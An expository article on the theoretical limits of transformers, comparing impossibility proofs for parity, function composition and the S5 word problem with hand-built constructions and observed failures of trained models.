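# What transformers cannot compute and what trained models fail to do: formal limits compared with observed failures

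## What it means to say that a transformer cannot do a task

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and within a few years theorists were asking which computations it can carry out at all. They answered with proofs, often showing that no transformer of a certain kind can compute a given function. Other researchers trained transformers on small puzzles, or gave the puzzles to existing language models, and recorded wrong answers. People summarise both kinds of finding as "transformers can't do X", but the proofs cover every transformer of a certain kind, while the experiments test particular trained models. Distinguishing the two requires some definitions.

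### From text to the next token

A transformer receives text as a sequence of $n$ tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. An input layer turns each token into a vector (a list of $d$ numbers) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of $L$ layers, each of which takes in $n$ vectors, one per token, and outputs $n$ new ones.

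Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on every position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the current vector at position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and its output at $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

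Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Positions whose keys match the query at $i$ get most of the weight. A layer computes several of these averages in parallel, and each one is called an attention head. In models that generate text, the average at position $i$ includes only that position and earlier ones.

After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from the input tokens to one next token. For a yes-or-no task, the output at the final position gives the answer, "yes" or "no". The matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the rest contain the weights, which are set during training and fixed afterwards. A checkpoint is a single trained model with fixed weights. The architecture class is the set of all transformers of a given design, over every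 possible setting of the weights.

Within a transformer layer, none of the $n$ outputs depends on any other output of that layer, so a machine with enough processors can compute them all at once. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so the number of sequential steps in a forward pass depends on the number of layers. A six-layer stack goes through six layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand, although the total amount of arithmetic grows roughly with $n^2$. Vaswani and colleagues contrasted this with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one symbol at a time, carries a state along, and needs on the order of $n$ sequential operations per layer. They wanted the parallelism because it makes training fast. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggest that this parallelism also limits what a model can compute, so that any architecture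 as parallelizable as the transformer will share its limits, though they call the idea speculative.

### Three tasks

Most of the literature comes back to a few toy problems.

Parity is the task of saying whether a bit string contains an even or an odd number of ones. The string 1101 has three, so the answer is "odd". Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the everyday example of a light switch, where 1 means "flip it" and 0 means "leave it alone". Changing any one bit changes the answer, so computing parity requires reading every bit.

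Function composition means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt states that Ann's teacher is Ruth, Ben's teacher is Omar, Ruth's father is Karl, and Omar's father is Luis, and the task is to name the father of Ann's teacher. One lookup gives Ruth, and a second uses that result to find Karl. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, define the problem with a function $g$ from a set $A$ to a set $B$ and a function $f$ from $B$ to a set $C$. The prompt lists every value of $g$ and $f$, one sentence each, and the task is to find $f(g(x))$. The problem grows as more people are added to the lists, but the number of lookups stays at two. In a variant called iterated composition, the number of lookups grows too.

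State tracking is the broadest of the three. A text describes a sequence of updates to some system, and the task is to give the system's final state. For example, suppose five cups are in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2 changes the row to C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and $S_5$ is the set of 120 rearrangements that lead from one order to another. The S5 word problem is to find the single rearrangement equivalent to a sequence of these rearrangements, which can be of any length. Merrill and colleagues point out that the same structure appears in less artificial tasks, such as evaluating code that swaps variables or following a chess game from a list of source and target squares.

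Parity is a state-tracking problem too, with two states. It is a milder one, and part of the reason is that order doesn't matter: 1101 and 0111 have the same parity. With the cups it does matter. Swapping positions 3 and 5 before 1 and 3 gives E B A D C after two moves, where the original sequence gave C B E D A. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort state-tracking problems into four levels by the kind of assignment that a programmer would need:

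- writing a variable once and never again (`let x = 4`)
- overwriting a variable with a new value (`x = 4`, later `x = 2`)
- updating a variable from its own old value (`x = x + 3`)
- updating variables from one another (`(x, y) = (y, x)`)

Parity is at the level of self-reference because computing it means adding 1 to a counter that wraps around at 2, while the cups are at the hardest level.

### Circuits, and a ladder of classes

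A transformer can compute a lot in parallel within one step, so a fixed number of sequential steps doesn't by itself rule out parity or any other task. To work out what a fixed number of steps can compute, theorists use the Boolean circuit, a model from complexity theory.

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits on its incoming wires, which come from the circuit's input or from other gates, and the output of one gate is the circuit's answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, for some fixed $k$. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the number of sequential steps. Transformers are compared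 with circuits by depth, because a stack of $L$ layers and a circuit of constant depth both perform a bounded number of sequential steps.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length. A task defined for all lengths needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length $n$, and complexity classes describe how size and depth grow along the family. If the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, a family can solve problems that no computer program can, because the right answer can be wired in at each length. So theorists usually require uniform families, in which one simple procedure produces the circuit for any given $n$. The classes below are uniform, and the size of their circuits grows at most polynomially with $n$.

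| Class | What it allows | Example | Is the next class strictly larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | a fixed number of table lookups | yes, proven |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | parity, majority, sorting, multiplication | conjectured |
| NC1 | depth growing with $\log n$; gates with at most two inputs | S5 word problem | conjectured |
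| P | any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | solving systems of linear equations | |

Parity shows what threshold gates add. For a string of four bits, threshold gates can test in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and four. "At least three and not four" means exactly three. An OR gate over "exactly one" and "exactly three" then gives the parity, and for 1101 it outputs 1, for odd. Longer strings need more gates but no more depth, so parity is in TC0. It is a theorem that parity lies outside AC0, so constant depth is not enough without threshold gates. Majority, the question of whether more than half the bits are 1, also lies outside AC0, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) use it in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* to show that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

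A circuit can also track the cups by combining the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. A sequence of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds. Each round is a small circuit of fixed depth, so the total depth grows with the logarithm of the length, and the S5 word problem is in NC1. Nobody knows how to solve it in constant depth. The problem is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it with little computation, so a constant-depth threshold circuit for the cups would make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but no one has proved it, and Petty and colleagues still state it as an assumption in 2026. Rearrangements of three or four objects also depend on order, but they have a simpler algebraic structure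 (the groups are "solvable", and $S_5$ is not) and their word problems stay inside TC0.

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no one has ruled out TC0 = P, and according to Merrill and colleagues, no polynomial-time problem is known for certain to lie outside TC0. So while some problems can be proved to lie outside AC0 without any assumptions, the claim that the cups problem is not in TC0 depends on an unproven assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, covered in the next section, places a broad class of transformers inside TC0, so the claim that these transformers cannot solve the cups problem depends on the same assumption.

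Composing two functions is easy even for AC0. To check whether the father of Ann's teacher is Karl, a circuit can test every person in parallel for whether they are Ann's teacher and whether their father is Karl. If composition is hard for a transformer, these complexity classes therefore don't explain why, and Peng and colleagues look for the obstacle in how many bits a layer of a given size can bring together at one position. Iterated composition is different, because with five people and functions that never send two of them to the same person, it is the cup problem.

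### Three claims that share one sentence

Here $T_w$ is the transformer with weights $w$, $T_w(x)$ is its answer on input $x$, and $F(x)$ is the correct answer. "Transformers cannot do this task" can mean at least three things.

It can be a claim about an architecture class. The class can do the task if one setting of the weights is right on every input of every length, $\exists w\, \forall x:\ T_w(x) = F(x)$, which is also how Petty and colleagues define solving a problem. The impossibility claim is the negation:

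$$\forall w\, \exists x:\ T_w(x) \neq F(x)$$

To say that a transformer cannot do a task is a claim about expressivity, meaning which functions a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights. The claim covers every setting, including those that no training run would reach. For it to be true, each setting needs to fail on only one input, which may differ between settings and may be extremely long. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own results apply only to "large enough" inputs, so a transformer might still solve the same problems easily when the input length $n$ is small.

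Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, give two reasons for considering inputs of every length. The first is that a maximum length makes every task finite, and then most distinctions between classes vanish. For example, there are only about two million bit strings of up to 20 bits, and a big enough network could store the parity of each. The second is that the maximum lengths of practical models keep growing. The order of the quantifiers also matters. Some constructions choose new weights for each length ($\forall n\, \exists w\, \forall x$ of length $n$), which is a weaker result because someone would have to train a different transformer for each maximum length.

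The phrase "of a given design" also covers several choices, including precision, the number of bits used to store each internal number. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. But at fixed precision, the weight $1/n$ in a uniform average over $n$ positions rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough, so many theorists let precision grow with $\log n$. Strobl and colleagues list other choices, such as the attention rule and the position vectors, and trace some apparent contradictions between theorems to differences in these choices.

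The same sentence can be a claim about a training method. A method $M$ comprises a design, a supply of examples, an optimiser with its settings, and a random seed $s$ that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. It returns weights $M(s)$. The claim is now that for all seeds, or for most,

$$\exists x:\ T_{M(s)}(x) \neq F(x)$$

Learnability concerns which functions a given training procedure finds. The procedure may never reach weights that do the task perfectly, even if they exist. The inputs of interest are often longer than any in the training data, and a network that stays correct on them has achieved length generalization. For parity, one might claim that training with a particular recipe on strings of up to 40 bits produces, in nearly every run, a network that makes mistakes on strings of 80 bits. The same claim about another recipe would need separate evidence. Strobl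 and colleagues treat expressivity as a prerequisite for trainability, and a later section discusses which other inferences hold between these kinds of claim.

Lastly, it can be a claim about a checkpoint, which has fixed weights $\hat{w}$ from one training run. The claim is that $T_{\hat{w}}(x) \neq F(x)$ for a stated share of a finite list of test inputs. The smallest example is "This model answered 'even' for 1101." Anyone with access to the model can check the claim quickly. The input includes the wording of the prompt, so the same puzzle in different words is, strictly, a different $x$.

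### One pass, many passes, or a tool

All of this assumed that $T_w(x)$ is the output of one forward pass. Deployed language models rarely work under that restriction, because they can place intermediate tokens between the question and the answer. If the model generates these tokens itself and then reads them back, they are called a chain of thought. In the cups example, the model could write out the row after every swap, so that it only has to apply one swap to the previous line to get the next.

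Kolaitis and Sengupta's definition allows a model to generate some number $t(n)$ of intermediate tokens on an input of length $n$, with each token joining the input for the next forward pass. Each token requires another pass through all $L$ layers, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the input. The one-pass theorems do not cover such a model, and Merrill and Sabharwal state that a decoder which conditions on its own earlier output violates their formal setup. Padding tokens are blank, and if they are all in place before the pass begins, they add positions that can work in parallel but no sequential steps.

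Giving the model a tool changes the system being tested again. If the model can write a few lines of Python and have an interpreter run them, the interpreter tracks the cups and the model turns the description into code. The same checkpoint might then fail when it must answer at once but succeed with a chain of thought or an interpreter. The claim "the model got the cups wrong" is incomplete without the setup that produced the answer and, for a chain of thought, the number of tokens the model was allowed.

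## Impossibility proofs for a single forward pass

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs that certain kinds of transformers cannot compute parity. Its strongest results are for hard attention, a simplified form in which the position with the highest score gets all the weight and ties go to the leftmost position. In ordinary "soft" attention, every position gets some weight. Hahn considered the simplification reasonable because heads in trained models often put most of their weight on one or a few positions.

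### Hard attention

Hahn shows that if each head attends only to the position with the highest score, fixing some of the input bits can make a transformer's output depend on at most $c$ input bits, where $c$ is the same for every input length $n$. This can be done while leaving any chosen share of the bits free, say 90%. He fixes bits that produce very high scores for many heads at once, so those heads attend to the fixed positions whatever the free bits are. Fixing a small share of the bits is enough to make every vector in the first layer depend on a bounded number of inputs. A small table at each position can then replace the first layer, and he repeats the argument on the next one until no layers are left.

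This means the transformer cannot compute parity. A long enough string has a free bit that does not affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

Hahn applies the same method to bracket languages, where the task is to decide whether every bracket in a string has a partner of the right type in the right place. The adversary makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets. The middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, and the output depends on too few positions to distinguish the two cases. The method doesn't work for every task. A head with hard attention can check perfectly whether a string consists entirely of ones by looking for a zero. The method fails here because an adversary who fixes a single zero also fixes the correct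 output.

The theorem allows unlimited precision, any activation function and any weights, but it applies only to long inputs, and the constants in the proof can make the required length very large. If every vector depends on at most $c$ inputs before Hahn removes a layer, the bound afterwards is $c(2^c kH + 1)$, where $H$ is the number of heads and $k$ is a constant that the proof needs to be large. With one head and $k = 10$, chosen only for illustration, the bound goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. For that two-layer network, the proof guarantees a mistake only on strings with more than 440 million free bits, though mistakes may well start at much shorter lengths.

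### Soft attention

With soft attention, the adversary can't capture a head completely, so Hahn uses a different argument. If all attention scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, then no position can get more weight than

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

For $A = 2$ and a string of 10,001 tokens, the limit is about 0.005. Changing one input symbol therefore has only a small effect on the averages at other positions. Hahn also assumes that the feed-forward parts are Lipschitz continuous, so they can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a constant factor. Since the number of layers is fixed, the effect of changing one symbol (other than the last) on the final vector shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

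Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, yet on long inputs the network must give them almost the same probability of being odd. Hahn concludes that the network's cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct answer, approaches that of guessing. The theorem limits confidence rather than accuracy. A network could still classify every string correctly by giving "odd" a probability of 0.5001 for every odd string and 0.4999 for every even one. Hahn explains that he could not prove equally strong limits on accuracy because doing so would settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ, a major open problem in complexity theory.

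The constants matter here too. For $A = 5$, the limit on a position's weight is above 1 for strings shorter than about 22,000 tokens, so it does not constrain them. Strobl and colleagues point out that the theorem needs both of its conditions, Lipschitz continuity and the requirement of confident probabilities. The next section describes hand-built transformers that compute parity by dropping one or the other.

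### From AC0 to TC0

Hahn's impossibility proofs cover particular tasks. Later work placed whole classes of transformers inside circuit classes, so a single theorem shows that those transformers cannot compute any task outside the circuit class.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) showed in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that hard-attention transformers stay inside AC0. As Strobl and colleagues explain, the proof relies on each position needing only about $\log n$ bits of information. A hard-attention head copies from one position, so after a fixed number of layers a vector depends on a fixed number of tokens and their positions, and $\log n$ bits are enough to name a position. A circuit can find the position with the highest score by comparing all pairs of scores in parallel, using only AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity and majority lie outside AC0, so hard-attention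 transformers can compute neither.

*Saturated Transformers Are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2022) changes how ties are handled, so that all positions with the highest score share the attention weight equally. If every position ties, the head averages the whole input, which for a bit string gives the fraction of ones. Comparing this fraction with one half gives majority, so these transformers can compute a function outside AC0. The paper's upper bound is non-uniform TC0, in which the circuits for different input lengths need not be related.

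Merrill and Sabharwal then proved the bound for soft attention, with uniform circuits and precision that grows with $\log n$. Their proof converts a transformer into a threshold circuit, and it starts from an observation about small inputs. If each vector takes up $c \log_2 n$ bits, there are only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible vectors. A circuit can therefore store any function of one vector as a complete table. It needs an AND gate to recognise each possible input and an OR gate for each output bit, plus NOT gates, so its depth is 3. For $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 2$, a vector has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows, which is $n^2$. The circuit then reproduces the transformer as follows:

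1. A table at each position converts the token and its position number into the starting vector (depth 3).
2. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, a table gives the attention weight before normalisation. The circuit has a separate copy of the table for each pair, so it computes all the weights at once (depth 3).
3. For each $i$, a threshold circuit adds up these $n$ weights to get the denominator in the attention formula (depth $d_\oplus$).
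4. A table multiplies each vector by its weight and divides by the denominator (depth 3).
5. A threshold circuit adds the $n$ results, which gives the output of the head (depth $d_\oplus$).
6. A table combines the outputs of the heads with the old vector and applies the feed-forward part (depth 3).

The first step happens once and the other five happen in every layer, so a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

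$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)L$$

The constant $d_\oplus$ is the depth needed to add $n$ numbers, and it does not depend on $n$. With six layers, the total depth is $57 + 12d_\oplus$. Only the two additions need threshold gates. Without these gates, the additions would be impossible, since the last binary digit of a sum of $n$ bits is the parity of those bits.

Because the tables can hold any function, the proof covers every setting of the weights. It also covers any other scoring function for positions, as long as the precision stays within the limit and the function needs little memory to compute. The memory condition makes the circuits uniform, because it lets a machine with about $\log n$ bits of memory write out the whole circuit. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) later proved the result for a stricter kind of uniformity, in which a machine can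 answer any question about the circuit's wiring in time proportional to $\log n$.

| Attention | Precision | Upper bound | Does the bound rule out parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard, one position | any | AC0 | yes |
| soft, or shared between ties | fixed | AC0 | yes |
| shared between ties | floating-point, not fixed | non-uniform TC0 | no |
| soft | grows with $\log n$ | uniform TC0 | no |

The second row, from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, assumes fixed precision, which real models have. For 16-bit models at ordinary lengths, though, the TC0 bound is the more useful description, because fixed precision makes a difference only on very long inputs. In the *Logic* paper, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate how many tokens a head can spread its weight over evenly before the weights round to zero. The limit is about 100 million tokens in float16 and $2^{134}$ in bfloat16, both 16-bit formats,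 but only about 2,000 in an 8-bit format.

The TC0 upper bound doesn't rule out any task in TC0, but it also doesn't show that transformers can do every such task. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can do exactly the tasks in TC0 if the width of their vectors may grow polynomially with $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that the class is smaller than TC0 for transformers with fixed weights.

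A constant-depth circuit can add multi-digit numbers because it can work out all the carries at once. A carry reaches a given digit exactly when some lower digit produces one and every digit in between passes it on, and a circuit can check every possible starting point in parallel. The proof by Merrill and Sabharwal even depends on constant-depth circuits that add $n$ numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless includes multi-digit addition among the tasks that a constant number of layers makes impossible, arguing that a carry must travel from digit to digit, one layer at a time. The TC0 bound therefore does not explain why a trained model gets long additions wrong.

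### Why tracking five cups is harder than tracking three

The S5 word problem is a better candidate for something transformers cannot do. It is complete for NC1, a result that Strobl and colleagues credit to Barrington (1989), whose proof turns logic gates into rearrangements of five objects.

Take a row of five cups and two moves:

- Move A sends the cup in position 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1.
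- Move B sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1.

Doing A, then B, then undoing A, then undoing B moves every cup to a new place: 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1. Suppose one bit controls whether A and its undoing happen, and a second bit controls B and its undoing. If the first bit is 0, only B and its undoing can happen, and they cancel out, just as A and its undoing do if the second bit is 0. The row changes only if both bits are 1, so the four moves work as an AND gate.

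The combined move sends all five cups round a single cycle, as A and B do, so it can serve as the A or B of another gate once the positions are renumbered. A NOT gate takes one extra move, which undoes the cycle if it happened and creates one if it didn't. AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. Each AND gate uses both of its inputs twice, so each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most four times longer. A circuit of depth 10 becomes about a million moves, and one of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes $n^{2c}$ moves, which is still polynomial. Each move depends on only one input bit, so writing down the sequence takes very little computation. So anything that could track the cups in constant depth could also evaluate every circuit in NC1.

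The construction fails with three cups. Doing A, doing B, undoing A and then undoing B always rotates the row or leaves it unchanged. The order of two rotations makes no difference, so if A and B are themselves results of this kind, the four steps cancel and the second level of gates has no effect. With four cups, this happens one level later. A group is called solvable if everything cancels after a fixed number of levels, and $S_5$ is not solvable.

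Solvable groups also allow a shortcut. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, possibly combined with a reversal of the row, and a reversal changes the direction in which later rotations count. A threshold circuit can first work out whether the number of reversals up to each point in the sequence is even or odd. It can then add up the rotations, each with a plus or minus sign, and take the remainder after dividing by 3. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the sequence is. Nobody has found such a shortcut for five cups.

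Because it remains unproven that TC0 and NC1 differ, Strobl and colleagues write only that transformers "probably" cannot recognise this language. Other impossibility claims depend on other assumptions:

| Task | What must be true for TC0 to exclude it |
|---|---|
| computing the permanent of a 0/1 matrix | nothing unproven |
| S5 word problem; evaluating Boolean formulas | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| solving linear equations; checking whether a given grammar generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
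| deciding whether a Boolean formula has any solution (SAT) | TC0 ≠ NP |

The permanent of a 0/1 matrix is the number of ways to pick a single 1 from every row so that no two are in the same column. Its impossibility result is the only unconditional one in the table, though it depends on the stricter uniformity in the *Logic* paper. The other results need assumptions, which get weaker going down the table. NC1 is contained in P, and P in NP, so if TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from P and NP. Transformers could also turn out to be able to track the cups but not solve linear equations.

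### Composition and communication

Composing two functions is possible even in AC0, so Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou used communication complexity instead of circuit complexity. Communication complexity studies how many bits parties must exchange when each holds part of the input.

Suppose there are $m$ people, and $g$ and $f$ each map every person to a person. The last position, where the model has to produce the answer, receives information about $f$ only through attention. Each head at that position divides a weighted sum of value vectors by the sum of the weights. If the value vectors have $d$ entries, the sentences about $f$ contribute $d$ numbers to the first sum and one number to the second. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the last position receives at most $H(d+1)p$ bits of information about $f$.

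There are $m^m$ possible functions $f$, so specifying one takes $m \log_2 m$ bits. One layer must fail if

$$H(d+1)p < m \log_2 m$$

because two different functions, $f$ and $f'$, must then send exactly the same bits. They have different values for at least one person, $b$. Choose $g$ so that $g(x) = b$. The layer gives the same answer for $f$ and $f'$, though the correct answers differ. Sending only the relevant value of $f$ would take very few bits, but a single layer can't select it. The sentences about $f$ contribute their information in the same step in which the last position first learns what $g(x)$ is.

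For a layer with 8 heads, value vectors of 64 numbers and 16-bit precision, the left side is $8 \times 65 \times 16 = 8{,}320$ bits. With 1,024 people, the right side is 10,240 bits, so the layer must get some prompts wrong. The right side first exceeds the left at about 855 people. For 96 heads and value vectors of 128 numbers, the left side is 198,144 bits, and the right side exceeds it at roughly 14,350 people. Below these numbers, the argument doesn't show that the layer must fail, so it can't explain why a model fails with ten people. The proof only counts bits, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits.

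A second layer removes this obstacle, because the last position can find Ann's teacher in the first layer and use the result as its query in the second. A bound for deeper networks therefore needs longer compositions. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved such a bound for decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For any fixed $L$, a decoder with $L$ layers can compose $L$ functions exactly only if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Yuan and colleagues also describe this tradeoff. A model of fixed width must therefore fail once the lists of values are long enough, and this result is also unconditional.

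The result is consistent with the circuit bounds. Composing a fixed number of functions is in AC0, but that class allows circuits to grow polynomially with the input length, while a model with fixed weights stays the same size. Proving the same result for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, would be much harder. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that bounds for encoders would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which they say would be a technical breakthrough.

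### What the theorems leave open

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result applies only to long inputs and exact solutions. A network that gets only one string of each length wrong doesn't solve the task in their sense, though a tester might never find the error. They add that such negative results often extend to approximate solutions, but only where complexity theorists have proved that approximation is also hard.

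The third limit is that the result doesn't cover a decoder that reads back its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal explain in the *Logic* paper that the result still applies if the model is a decoder instead of an encoder, or if it predicts one next token instead of answering yes or no.

The restriction to long inputs can't be removed by a cleverer proof, because any task with a maximum length is within reach of some transformer. Suppose that inputs have exactly $N$ bits. Give the network one head per position, which copies that position's bit to the last position. The last position then holds the whole string, and the feed-forward part can have one unit for every string whose answer is "yes". For a string $s$ that contains $|s|$ ones, the unit computes

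$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i:\,s_i=1} x_i - \sum_{i:\,s_i=0} x_i - |s| + 1\Big)$$

which is 1 if the input $x$ equals $s$ and 0 otherwise. Adding up the units gives the correct answer for every input. Shorter strings can be handled by adding a blank symbol. Hahn makes the same point about his own theorems: for any maximum length there is a transformer that is always right, but its layers, heads or weights have to grow with that length.

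Half of all bit strings have odd parity, so this network needs 524,288 units for strings of 20 bits and about 550 billion for 40 bits. For some tasks, no design can avoid such growth. There are $2^{2^N}$ different yes-or-no tasks on strings of $N$ bits, but a network whose weights take up $B$ bits in total has at most $2^B$ settings. A design that can cover every task therefore needs $B$ to be at least $2^N$, which is about a trillion bits for $N = 40$.

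Tasks with more structure need far smaller networks. A network can compute parity by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd, which takes about $N$ units instead of $2^{N-1}$. The cup task needs more layers instead of an enormous table. If the network combines moves in pairs, doubling the maximum number of moves adds only one round.

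## Hand-built transformers that solve supposedly impossible tasks

Hahn's theorems left open whether a transformer with soft attention could classify every bit string by parity if its answers didn't have to be confident. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed that it can by writing down weights that classify every string correctly.

### Parity in two layers

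The network's input is a start marker at position 0, followed by the bits at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $n$ be the number of tokens including the marker, and $k$ the number of ones. Since $k$ is at most $n-1$, position $k$ always exists. The network finds that position and checks whether it is odd or even. To allow this, the vector at position $i$ contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$.

In the first layer all attention scores are zero, so every position averages over the whole string. This gives $k/n$, the fraction of ones, and also $1/n$, the average of an entry that is 1 only at the marker. From these and $i/n$, the feed-forward part at position $i$ computes

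$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\Big]$$

which is $1/n$ if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. This value is a flag that marks position $k$.

The second layer has two heads at the marker. The first gives odd positions a score of $c$ and even positions a score of $-c$, where $c$ can be any positive constant, and the second does the opposite. Each head averages the flags, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. The result $s$ is positive if the flag is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one. For 1101, with $c = 1$, the numbers are:

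| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | marker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $i/n$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weight, first head | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.056 |
| Weight, second head | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.306 |

The string has three ones, so the flag is at position 3, although the bit there is a 0. This gives $s = 0.2 \times (0.416 - 0.041) = 0.075$, which the output step turns into a probability of 0.519 for "odd". For 1100, the flag moves to position 2, $s$ is $-0.050$, and the probability of "odd" is 0.488, so the transformer classifies both strings correctly.

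The network gives the right answer a probability barely above one half, and the margin shrinks as strings get longer. For even $n$, $s$ is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$. With 1,000 tokens, its magnitude is about 0.0000015, and the probability of the right answer is about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak programmed the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its cross-entropy approached that of guessing, as Hahn had predicted.

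They restored the confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector $x$ to

$$\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They store each number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and the vectors have 18 entries instead of 9. An extra layer then reduces the final vector to $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$. If $\epsilon = 0$, normalisation turns its first entry into exactly 3 or $-3$, however small $s$ was. A large enough output weight then brings the probability as close to 1 as desired. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, an $s$ of 0.0000015 comes out of this last step as only about 0.0005. In their tests, a positive $\epsilon$ gave better cross-entropy than no normalisation, but it still approached that of guessing on long strings.

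Chiang and Cholak then tried to train a transformer on parity, using the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors as the hand-built network. It did not learn the task, in this setting or many others. They also took the finished solution and varied only the weight that produces $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. Cross-entropy oscillated so rapidly around that value that gradient descent would struggle to recover the solution even after a small disturbance. It oscillates because a small error in the weight can change the answer. If the weight is 1.002 and the string has 500 ones, for example, the network looks for position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong answer.

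### Which of Hahn's conditions no longer hold

Hahn's theorem about hard attention does not apply to the two-layer network, because the network's first layer averages over all positions. Without layer normalisation, the network is consistent with his theorem about soft attention, because that theorem limits only confidence. The confident version uses layer normalisation with $\epsilon$ set to zero, which violates the theorem's condition of Lipschitz continuity. Strobl and colleagues point out that layer normalisation is Lipschitz continuous exactly when $\epsilon > 0$, and that every implementation they know of uses a positive value.

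Chiang and Cholak found a third way around Hahn's limit on confidence, using the even simpler task of deciding whether a string begins with a 1. The limit applies here too, because changing the first bit changes the answer. They avoid it by multiplying all scores by $\log n$, which breaks the condition that scores have a fixed bound. If the first position had a score of 1 and the others 0, the first now counts $e^{\log n} = n$ times as much as each of the others, so its share of the weight stays near one half at any length.

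This change also helped trained transformers handle longer inputs. Ordinary transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000, while those with rescaled scores reached perfect accuracy at every training length tested. When English-to-Vietnamese translation models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, rescaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

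### How few layers parity needs

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is not enough to compute parity. Their argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a string where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of $n$.

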